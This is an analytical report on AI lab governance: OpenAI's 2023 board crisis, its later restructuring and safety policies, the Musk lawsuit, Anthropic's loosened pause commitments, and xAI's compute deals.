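The nonprofit controlled the company, and its bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without outside approval, a meeting or a warning. Three directors had left earlier in 2023 and nobody had replaced them. Six remained, including Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever and the three independent directors had four of the six votes, which was a majority.

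The independent directors held no equity. OpenAI had put its charter ahead of investors' returns, so the directors could lawfully make a decision that cost investors all their money.

Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI but had no seat on the board. According to a 2019 internal OpenAI memo described by GeekWire, it did have approval rights over "Major Decisions", such as changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. The board evidently didn't think these rights covered the choice of a chief executive, since it did not consult Microsoft.

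The board had about as much legal power as a nonprofit can have over a company. But the bylaws gave the directors no control over the Microsoft money and computers that OpenAI used to train its models, or over whether its staff resigned.

### Why the directors dismissed Altman

The board said in its announcement (OpenAI, 2023) that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no other reason and no examples.

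Toner gave examples in May 2024. Transformer reported her saying that Altman had not told the board about the launch of ChatGPT or his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had given directors inaccurate information about safety processes. She also said that executives had brought the board accusations of "psychological abuse". Two years later, in testimony quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026), she said there was "no one single cause" for the removal and described a pattern that included resistance to the board's oversight.

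Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that opened by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would otherwise find a way to end the discussions. In a deposition in October 2025, he said that most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had believed her without checking with the other people involved. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters.

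One of the complaints bears directly on the pace of releases. An internal safety board reviewed OpenAI's new models before they went out. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, describes Murati's testimony that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review. Sutskever's memo had a section on what seems to be the same incident, involving GPT-4 Turbo, an updated, cheaper version of GPT-4. But under questioning, he said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. So there is sworn testimony that Altman misled a colleague about a safety check, but no good evidence that OpenAI released anything sooner because of it.

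The directors were also fighting over board seats. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that criticised OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and praised Anthropic for delaying the release of Claude. Sutskever thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He told Altman, at least at one point, that he supported removing Toner from the board, but a few weeks later he voted with her to remove Altman.

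Altman has said there was a "breakdown of trust" and a big difference of opinion. According to KTVU, he testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board.

None of these accounts describes a plan to slow OpenAI down. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This finding calls for some caution, because OpenAI never published a full report and *The New Yorker* later found that no written one existed. On pace, however, the directors who voted for the dismissal have said little that contradicts it. The episode is therefore better evidence of whether a nonprofit board could change who ran a frontier lab than of whether it could have ordered a pause.

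### The five days

The directors told Murati on Thursday evening that she would be interim chief executive. On Friday she phoned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of his dismissal. The directors dismissed Altman over a video call at noon Pacific time and published the announcement. They also removed Brockman as the board's chairman but said he would stay at the company. He resigned within hours, and so did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers.

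On Saturday the directors discussed bringing Altman back. Meanwhile, Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. By that evening they had papers ready to file as soon as the relevant office in Washington State opened on Monday.

On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. Murati was working to get them back, so the board replaced her as chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shear had written that September that he favoured slowing AI development, and that if the current speed was a 10 he would aim for a 1 or 2.

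Shear did not try to put this into practice. He said he had taken the job only because the board supported selling OpenAI's models. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, he threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. He held the post for two days. Late on Sunday, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft, and dozens of OpenAI employees said they were quitting.

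On Monday nearly the whole staff, eventually about 745 of 770 people, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. He testified at the trial that he changed sides because he cared for OpenAI and "didn't want it to be destroyed", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. Murati testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller explanation.

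Tuesday's bargaining was mostly about who would sit on the new board. Altman texted names to Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and they said which ones they could accept. Scott answered one name with a "strong strong no". After the court released the names, GeekWire reported that the candidate was Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he objected to her and to the investor Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and that OpenAI's board was free to ignore him. The parties settled on Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo from the old board. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs without board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. He rejoined the board in March 2024 along with three new directors, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann,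 whom Nadella had suggested.

Witnesses disagree about how hard Microsoft pushed. Nadella said he never demanded Altman's reinstatement, while McCauley recalled that Nadella wanted to restore things to how they had been. The difference probably didn't matter much, because once Microsoft had offered a job to everyone at OpenAI, the directors could see that staff would leave for Microsoft if they refused to reinstate Altman.

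The staff's motives are harder to determine. Many were loyal to Altman, and the board had given them no reason to change their minds. They also had money at stake, since investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The letter is poor evidence for the competition view's claim that staff leave a lab that falls behind, because OpenAI had not fallen behind. It does show how quickly a lab could lose its researchers when a richer company was willing to take all of them. It does not show whether they would have made the same threat over a safety pause explained by a leader they trusted.

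### Predictions, and what happened to OpenAI

In the week of Altman's dismissal, some investors considered valuing their OpenAI stakes at zero. *The Economist* suggested that the dismissal might slow the whole AI industry. Rivals expected to hire OpenAI's researchers and win its customers. After Altman's return, by contrast, Fortune (2023) predicted that Nadella would meet less resistance to his "need for speed" and that OpenAI would move further from its safety-first roots.

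Most of the pessimistic forecasts assumed that Altman would stay away, so his return means that nobody can say whether they were wrong. They can still be compared with what OpenAI did afterwards. Its launches before and after the crisis were as follows:

| Product | When OpenAI had said it would come | When it came |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, preview for developers | Announced on release | 6 November 2023 |
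| Voice conversations for free ChatGPT users | No firm date | 21 November 2023 |
| GPT Store, a marketplace for customised chatbots | Late November 2023 | 10 January 2024 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, finished version for developers | Within weeks of 6 November | 9 April 2024 |
| GPT-4o, which handles text, images and speech | No public date | 13 May 2024 |

The GPT Store was the clearest example of a delay caused by the crisis. It opened about six weeks late, and OpenAI told developers that unexpected events had kept it busy. But the store sold access to models that already existed, so the delay had no obvious effect on research. OpenAI still released the voice feature to free users on the Tuesday of the crisis, when it had its third chief executive in five days and most of its staff were threatening to quit.

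GPT-4 Turbo looks like a larger delay, since developers waited five months for a version that OpenAI had promised within weeks, although the preview was available throughout. The crisis may have contributed, but an ordinary quality problem could explain most of the wait. Many users complained that winter that the model had started leaving tasks unfinished, and OpenAI released a new preview in January partly to fix this.

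Demand had also outgrown OpenAI's computing capacity, so the company stopped accepting new ChatGPT Plus subscribers on 14 November, three days before the dismissal. It resumed on 13 December. Someone who compared new subscriptions in early November with those in early December would find a steep drop and might well mistakenly attribute it to the board's decision.

The company's finances show no lasting damage. Press reports put its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $1.3 billion in October 2023, $1.6 billion at the end of that year and $3.4 billion by June 2024. The share sale went ahead after Altman's return, at about the planned price. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024 and, according to CBS News, at $852 billion by the time of the trial. Products released later explain much of those two valuations, and OpenAI might have grown faster without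 the disruption. But if any customers lost confidence and left, there were too few to make a visible difference to revenue.

Pachocki and the others who had left with Altman came back with him, so the brain drain did not take the form people expected. The best-known departures over the next six months were Andrej Karpathy, who had rejoined OpenAI in 2023 and left again in February 2024, and Sutskever, who left in May. Karpathy said that no particular event had prompted his decision. Sutskever's exit surely had something to do with the events of November. He was OpenAI's most famous researcher, but Pachocki replaced him as chief scientist the same day, and the reasoning research that produced o1 four months later continued. Several safety researchers also left that spring, which matters more for what OpenAI worked on than for how fast it moved.

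Fortune's forecast is hard to judge. OpenAI moved further from its original structure over the following two years, but its release dates don't show that it sped up after November. Fortune also expected the settlement to ease Microsoft's worries about competition regulators, but Britain's Competition and Markets Authority began a preliminary look at the partnership just over two weeks later.

### What rivals gained

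The Information, a technology news site, reported that more than 100 of OpenAI's customers contacted Anthropic during the crisis. Others approached Google Cloud, Microsoft's cloud business and Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells models to companies. Google DeepMind received more job applications. Cohere and Adept, a start-up building AI agents, tried to recruit OpenAI's staff, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce publicly offered to match their pay.

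An enquiry does not commit a worried customer to anything, and nobody has published how many of those 100 companies signed a contract. The hiring drives achieved little once Altman returned. Adept did not last long as an independent competitor. Amazon hired its chief executive and much of its team in June 2024.

Anthropic's gains did last, although the crisis may not have caused them. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic with an interest in a good result for the company, estimated that Anthropic's share of corporate spending on AI models rose from 12% in 2023 to 24% in 2024, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 34%. Even if the estimate is right, Anthropic released the much stronger Claude 3 models in March 2024, and a better product is a likelier explanation for a change over twelve months than five days of uncertainty. A reasonable guess is that the crisis persuaded some companies to test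 a second supplier, and that Claude 3 persuaded them to buy from it.

Microsoft may have drawn the most lasting lesson, that relying so heavily on OpenAI was risky. Nadella testified that his company had taken "a massive dependency" on OpenAI, according to GeekWire. In March 2024 he hired Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, and most of the staff of Suleyman's start-up Inflection to build AI products inside Microsoft. The timing suggests a response to the events of November, though Microsoft had other reasons to want its own AI group.

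### Why GPT-4's long lead says little about the crisis

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI set a record with GPT-4 in March 2023 and did not set another until the finished version of GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. In between, Anthropic took first place with Claude 3 Opus, released on 4 March 2024 (the index dates it to the end of February), and kept the lead for about five weeks. The dates alone do not show that the removal of OpenAI's chief executive slowed the company and let Anthropic overtake it.

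The dates do not support the claim that the crisis slowed OpenAI. Eight of the thirteen months between OpenAI's records had passed before the board acted. Altman had said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so there was no imminent successor to delay. Long gaps were also normal for OpenAI, which had taken almost three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Its rivals had no such crisis and took just as long to catch up. Google announced its Gemini models in December 2023 but did not release the largest one until February 2024. Anthropic released Claude 2.1 on 21 November, during the crisis, but it fell far short of GPT-4, then the top model.

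A generous estimate is that the crisis delayed the finished GPT-4 Turbo by six weeks, as long as it delayed the GPT Store. Without that delay, the model would have come out in the last days of February, about a week before Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI would have kept or shared first place that spring, but the frontier would have advanced at most about a week sooner, because Anthropic was about to reach the same level.

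### If the board had held firm

Microsoft was ready to hire all of OpenAI's staff, which its executives estimated would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. Nadella said in his deposition that he did not want to hire them, but that "the worst outcome" would have been for them to join Microsoft's competition. Courthouse News reported that he was also trying to reassure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue. In an interview on the Monday of the crisis, he said Microsoft had the people, computing power, data and intellectual property rights to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

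Most of the work would therefore have moved to Microsoft. OpenAI's models already ran in Microsoft's data centres, and Microsoft held a licence to the technology, so the team would not have started from nothing. But not every researcher who signed the letter wanted to work for a large software company, and some would have gone to Google, Anthropic or new start-ups. Investors were considering lawsuits, and Shear and the directors would still have had OpenAI's name, its contracts and a claim on its models. A disruption of several months seems plausible, though there is no basis for a precise estimate.

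Even a disruption of that length would not have delayed the next record on the index, because Anthropic set it in March with a model that did not depend on OpenAI. Later progress was more vulnerable to a disruption at OpenAI, since rivals needed about four months to match o1, its first reasoning model, even with the release to learn from. Reuters reported during the crisis that some researchers had warned the board about a reasoning project called Q*, which later press accounts describe as a forerunner of o1. If the people on that project had scattered, reasoning models might have arrived noticeably later. This is the best argument that the directors could have slowed progress at the frontier by refusing to give in, though they do not seem to have considered it.

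A move to Microsoft would also have ended the nonprofit's authority over the research. The same people would have built much the same models for a public company, without a charter or an independent board overseeing them. If the board had refused to reinstate the chief executive, development could easily have ended up less restrained.

The directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. The merger would have put two of the three strongest labs under Dario Amodei, who had already delayed the release of one chatbot. If the merged lab had kept its staff, it could have sustained a longer pause than either lab could alone.

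The merger talks with Anthropic ended quickly. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Sutskever testified that Anthropic was excited at first and that "practical obstacles" then stopped the deal. News reports at the time said Amodei had declined. Sutskever opposed a merger and said Toner, a fellow director, had suggested it, which she disputes. The obstacles were probably serious, since Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic, Microsoft's approval rights apparently covered mergers, and OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back, not Amodei.

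### The directors' defence

During the crisis, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever, who was there, recalled in his deposition that she put it even more directly.

The remark shocked many employees, but it follows from OpenAI's founding documents. The directors' duty was to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, and the company was a means to that end. OpenAI had already accepted in its charter that it might one day have to stop competing and help a safer project. If directors must always save the company, the nonprofit has very little control over it, because staff and investors can defeat any decision by threatening to leave.

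Sutskever said he could imagine extreme situations in which Toner's answer would be right, but that in November 2023 the answer was "definitely" no. He had good reason to think so. Nobody on the board had claimed that OpenAI was about to release something catastrophic, and destroying the company would have ended the nonprofit's influence while leaving Microsoft with the researchers, the chips and the knowledge. Toner's principle is sound for a lab that is the only one able to build a dangerous system, but much weaker for a lab whose staff can resume their work at another company.

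Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They argued that even well-meant self-regulation ends up unenforceable without outside oversight, a line that TIME (2024) quotes in its profile of Toner, who wants governments to intervene. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims about OpenAI, and cited WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not led to the dismissal.

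Profit incentives clearly mattered, since Microsoft's investment, the pending share sale and the $25 billion estimate all favoured Altman's return. But the board also made mistakes that had little to do with profit. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience, and Nadella called it "amateur city". The directors gave Murati less than a day's notice and could not give Nadella, Shear or OpenAI's employees a satisfactory reason for the removal. If the board had found a willing successor and given the examples that Toner gave six months later, it might have kept a good part of the staff, but it would still have needed Microsoft to keep supplying the computers.

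## 2024 to early 2026: new ownership at OpenAI and looser pause commitments

The settlement of November 2023 left OpenAI's nonprofit in legal control of the company, although staff and Microsoft had shown they could reverse the nonprofit's biggest decision. Over the next two and a half years, OpenAI lost many of its best-known safety researchers, replaced capped returns with ordinary shares, and added a clause about less careful rivals to its safety policy. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause even if rivals did not. If a lab's own rules hold it back, both labs should have sped up relative to other developers as those rules loosened.

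### Safety staff leave, and tests get shorter

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in the same week in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Greg Brockman replied to Leike, for himself and Altman, that they did not yet know when OpenAI would reach its safety bar for future releases, and that it would be fine if reaching it delayed those releases.

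Leike and co-founder John Schulman both went to Anthropic in 2024. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left that October, and OpenAI closed his team too. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a press summary, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups.

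Leike left OpenAI, a leading lab, because he thought it cared too little about safety, so a lab can lose people by moving fast as well as by falling behind. The departures over safety probably slowed OpenAI only slightly, since most of those who left were not building its next models.

Press accounts of OpenAI's testing are more informative about competitive pressure. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week that May and planned the launch party before it knew the results. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which began the day after GPT-4o came out. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

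In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testing periods had shrunk over time, from up to six months for GPT-4 to less than a week for some o3 testers. One GPT-4 tester said some of that model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework, with more automated testing, shortly after these reports.

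Automated testing surely saves time, but it helps least with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Leads are now about three months, so a lab that tested every model for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would usually release it after a rival had caught up.

The competition view predicts shorter tests like these. OpenAI's new ownership cannot explain them, because the company shortened the tests while it still had a capped-profit structure.

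### Who owns and who controls OpenAI

OpenAI wanted a new structure because it needed more capital than investors would provide under the old one. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion round in March 2025, could cut its contribution if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year.

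OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and they had leverage because OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit with charitable assets in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She began her review in October 2024. OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in charge, and completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose the plan in court.

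At closing, the OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation can receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Investors' returns no longer have a cap.

The Foundation controls the corporation through special Class N shares rather than its 26% stake. These shares give the Foundation's board the sole right to appoint the corporation's directors, and the right to remove them. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the corporation needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or issue new shares that carry a vote on directors. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission. But the Foundation's directors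 could end this arrangement by choosing to give up the Class N shares.

Both states also required the corporation's directors to consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security. This is stricter than the usual balancing duty in a public benefit corporation, but someone has to decide which questions it covers. A proposal to release a model with a known hazard is clearly a safety question, while a plan to double spending on the next training run could be treated as an ordinary business decision, in which shareholders' interests count.

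Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board. The states gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two did not, and California required the rest to take annual training on their duty to the mission.

Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Altman's dismissal in 2023 was arguably an attempt to do so, but its failure supports his point. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the critics' coalition Not For Private Gain, counted 20 concessions and called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan, although still contrary to the charitable mission.

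### When the safety committee can stop a release

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to slow OpenAI down. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He can attend the corporation's board meetings and see all its board papers but cannot serve as one of its directors.

The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk before release, or halt the release altogether, even when the model falls below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own policy. California also required a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the corporation's actions on safety and security.

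Both agreements mention halting releases, but neither mentions halting a training run. The committee oversees safety practices in both development and deployment, so a determined chair might argue that the committee's approval right extends to training. If that right does not cover training, the committee can slow releases much more easily than research, since OpenAI's staff could keep using a model whose release was blocked.

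There is no public record of the committee itself ordering a halt. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that it could ask for a delay until OpenAI had taken certain precautions, but he would not say whether it ever had. In autumn 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal advisory group may review the company's own safety determinations and the committee oversees them, which means the committee supervises decisions that managers make.

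The lack of a public halt is only weak evidence that the committee has no effect. It meets in private, and managers who expect it to refuse a release may postpone the release before asking. But outsiders can't measure how much delay it has caused from its record so far.

### Musk's lawsuit over the mission

Musk's case was the most serious attempt to enforce OpenAI's founding mission in court. He first sued in 2024 and tried to undo the company's move away from its nonprofit structure. In March 2025 the judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, so OpenAI completed it before the trial.

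The nine jurors, whose verdict was advisory, deliberated for two hours, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). They found that any harm to Musk had happened before the legal cut-off dates, which International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022 for his three claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict on 18 May 2026. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the questions about timing and never reached the allegation that OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves at the charity's expense.

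Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. By late July 2026 his company xAI had filed an appeal there, but in a separate dispute over data-centre trade secrets.

The lawsuit had no visible effect on OpenAI's pace. OpenAI raised money, released models and changed its ownership while the case was pending. The ruling left its structure and its plans for a stock-market listing intact, as International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* noted. A victory for Musk might have disrupted all of this. Other labs learned that a donor who wants to enforce a founding mission should sue early, but they learned little about whether such a mission binds them, because the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

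### OpenAI's pace before and after the restructuring

Epoch AI's capability scores provide a rough way to check whether the old structure slowed OpenAI's progress. GPT-5 can serve as the dividing line because OpenAI released it less than three months before the restructuring.

| Period | OpenAI's top model at start and end | OpenAI's gain per year | Whole frontier's gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
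| December 2024 to August 2025 | o1 (142.3) to GPT-5 (150) | About 12 points | About 12 points |
| August 2025 to September 2026 | GPT-5 (150) to GPT-6 Astra (167) | About 16 points | About 16 points |

The gains are calculated here from Epoch's scores. OpenAI's gain equals the frontier's in both periods because OpenAI had the top model on all three dates. The table therefore cannot show whether OpenAI sped up relative to its rivals.

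The rise from 12 to 16 points a year is also unreliable. The first period lasted less than eight months, so an error of three points in o1's score alone would change that period's yearly rate by almost five points. Errors of that size are quite possible on this index, and Epoch fits a single trend of 14 points a year to the whole period since September 2024.

Time in first place is a better measure of relative pace. OpenAI had led for about seven months when Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it, three weeks after the restructuring. OpenAI regained first place within a month and then held it for about six months, so by this measure its position hardly changed.

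It may be too early to see an effect from the restructuring. OpenAI must have done much of the work on its December 2025 model beforehand, and it takes time to build data centres with new capital. In February 2026 OpenAI raised $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. Amazon supplied $50 billion of it, and the terms reportedly could depend on whether OpenAI went public or reached AGI. The new ownership probably made such a deal easier. But that month OpenAI also cut its target for spending on computing power, from $1.4 trillion to roughly $600 billion by 2030, so being able to sell ordinary shares had not removed every limit on its growth.

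### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

The labs' safety policies show competitive pressure more directly than their capability scores do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in areas such as cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, it requires them during development too, which can slow research as well as releases.

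In April 2025 OpenAI added a section allowing it to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer released a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

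OpenAI argues that withholding a dangerous capability protects people less once it is available elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The risk is that each lab cites another's lower standard to justify lowering its own.

The conditions would prevent the simplest version of that race. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate five and a rival's rate two. OpenAI may lower its safeguards to three, but no further. The rival cannot cite OpenAI to justify lowering its own safeguards, because OpenAI is still the more careful of the two. Standards fall further only if some lab cuts them for its own reasons. However, the least careful developer at the frontier now partly determines how careful OpenAI has to be.

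Rivals can also affect OpenAI's requirements without a public announcement. When OpenAI's internal advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The group then sends its recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and no use of the rival clause had come to light by then. The framework's loose wording had already caused a dispute. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach High in cybersecurity, and safety experts said that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its policy required against misaligned behaviour (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the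 requirement applied only to models that could also act independently over long periods, and that this model had not demonstrated that ability.

The text lists the requirement under long-range autonomy but says that a High or Critical capability in any tracked area triggers it, so it can be read either way. A lab that interprets its own rules can save time by choosing the more convenient reading, without changing the policy.

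### Anthropic gives up its unconditional pause

Anthropic had made a stronger promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, committing to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. In October 2024, Anthropic added an exception that allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protections.

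Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Its working definition is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

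- Anthropic is clearly ahead: it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures: Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

These promises do not apply when a close rival is careless, which is when competitive pressure is greatest. Anthropic kept the appendix containing them when it revised the policy in April 2026.

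Anthropic's promise to wait while it is ahead closely follows the delay arithmetic, since it gives up only the part of a pause that would outlast its lead. But without Anthropic's model to learn from, rivals might need much longer to catch up than their recent record suggests, so Anthropic could conclude too early that its lead had gone. The promise also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, which is hard to get when leads are so short.

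Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic (2026) added that its danger thresholds had proved harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but passing was not enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. It also said that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and that some of the security measures it might eventually need were beyond any single company. One executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are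 blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate the idea of such policies and now works at Anthropic, gave a less expected reason for loosening the commitments. He wrote that they had created pressure to understate models' capabilities in internal risk assessments. Staff have a reason not to find danger if finding it would automatically halt the company's development. This is a weakness of strict pause rules, though outside evaluators with full access could partly fix it without ending the pledge.

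Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, accepted that the policy made sense on its own terms but called the change disquieting. He thought Anthropic was playing word games when it wrote that it "cannot" make certain commitments alone, and that it should have written "will not". He argued that voluntary pledges were supposed to make it easier for governments to impose a common rule, and that by dropping its pledge, the lab with the strongest reputation for caution had admitted that such promises do not work. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told him that the company had hoped its commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, but that this had not happened. Kaplan also said that a lab that stopped training frontier models would have no real credibility to talk about their risks.

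Kaplan's argument is hard to test because it would justify staying at the frontier under almost any conditions. Hashim seems right about the pledge's political purpose. A promise to pause pressures rivals and governments only if they believe the lab would pause even at a disadvantage to itself, and Anthropic has now told them when it would no longer do so.

Anthropic announced the change while the Pentagon was threatening to cancel a $200 million contract over Anthropic's limits on military use, so some observers suspected a connection. A source cited in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* said the timing was unrelated.

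Loosening the pause commitment probably did not speed Anthropic up, at least at first. By the company's own account, it had never faced the choice between pausing and letting less careful rivals go ahead. The old policy had mainly led it to build better safeguards, including the filters against help with biological and chemical weapons that it introduced in May 2025. In November 2026, after dropping the unconditional pledge, it still delayed a training run by six weeks. Leaders who want to wait can evidently do so without a rule that forces them to. A rule matters more when leaders do not want to wait, and Anthropic loosened its own before that happened. Under the policy, the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can advise but has no separate veto.

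### xAI's chips go to Anthropic

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation. It had given up that status by May 2024, according to state records obtained by CNBC, while Musk was suing OpenAI for putting profit before its mission. xAI made the change so quietly that some accounts of OpenAI's restructuring in late 2025 still listed it as a public benefit corporation. In March 2025, xAI combined with X, Musk's social network. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* reported that in January 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, was considering a merger with xAI. The two had merged by late February.

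Musk controlled xAI throughout, so its loss of public-benefit status is a poor test of whether that status slows a lab. Directors who owe their seats to one owner are unlikely to use a legal duty against him.

The merged business then began supplying computing power to Anthropic, one of its main competitors. Between May and October 2026 Anthropic signed several agreements with SpaceXAI, as xAI is now known. Hindustan Times, quoting Anthropic's share prospectus, puts the total at up to $120.5 billion, over terms that run into 2029. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which it projected for December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, more than half of its $65 billion run rate at the end of July.

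Musk had mocked Anthropic as "MisAnthropic" that February, but his hostility evidently did not prevent the sale. The sale required neither a new data centre nor a change of ownership. A lab can rent spare chips to a rival that needs them, and within months the rival can train or serve more models.

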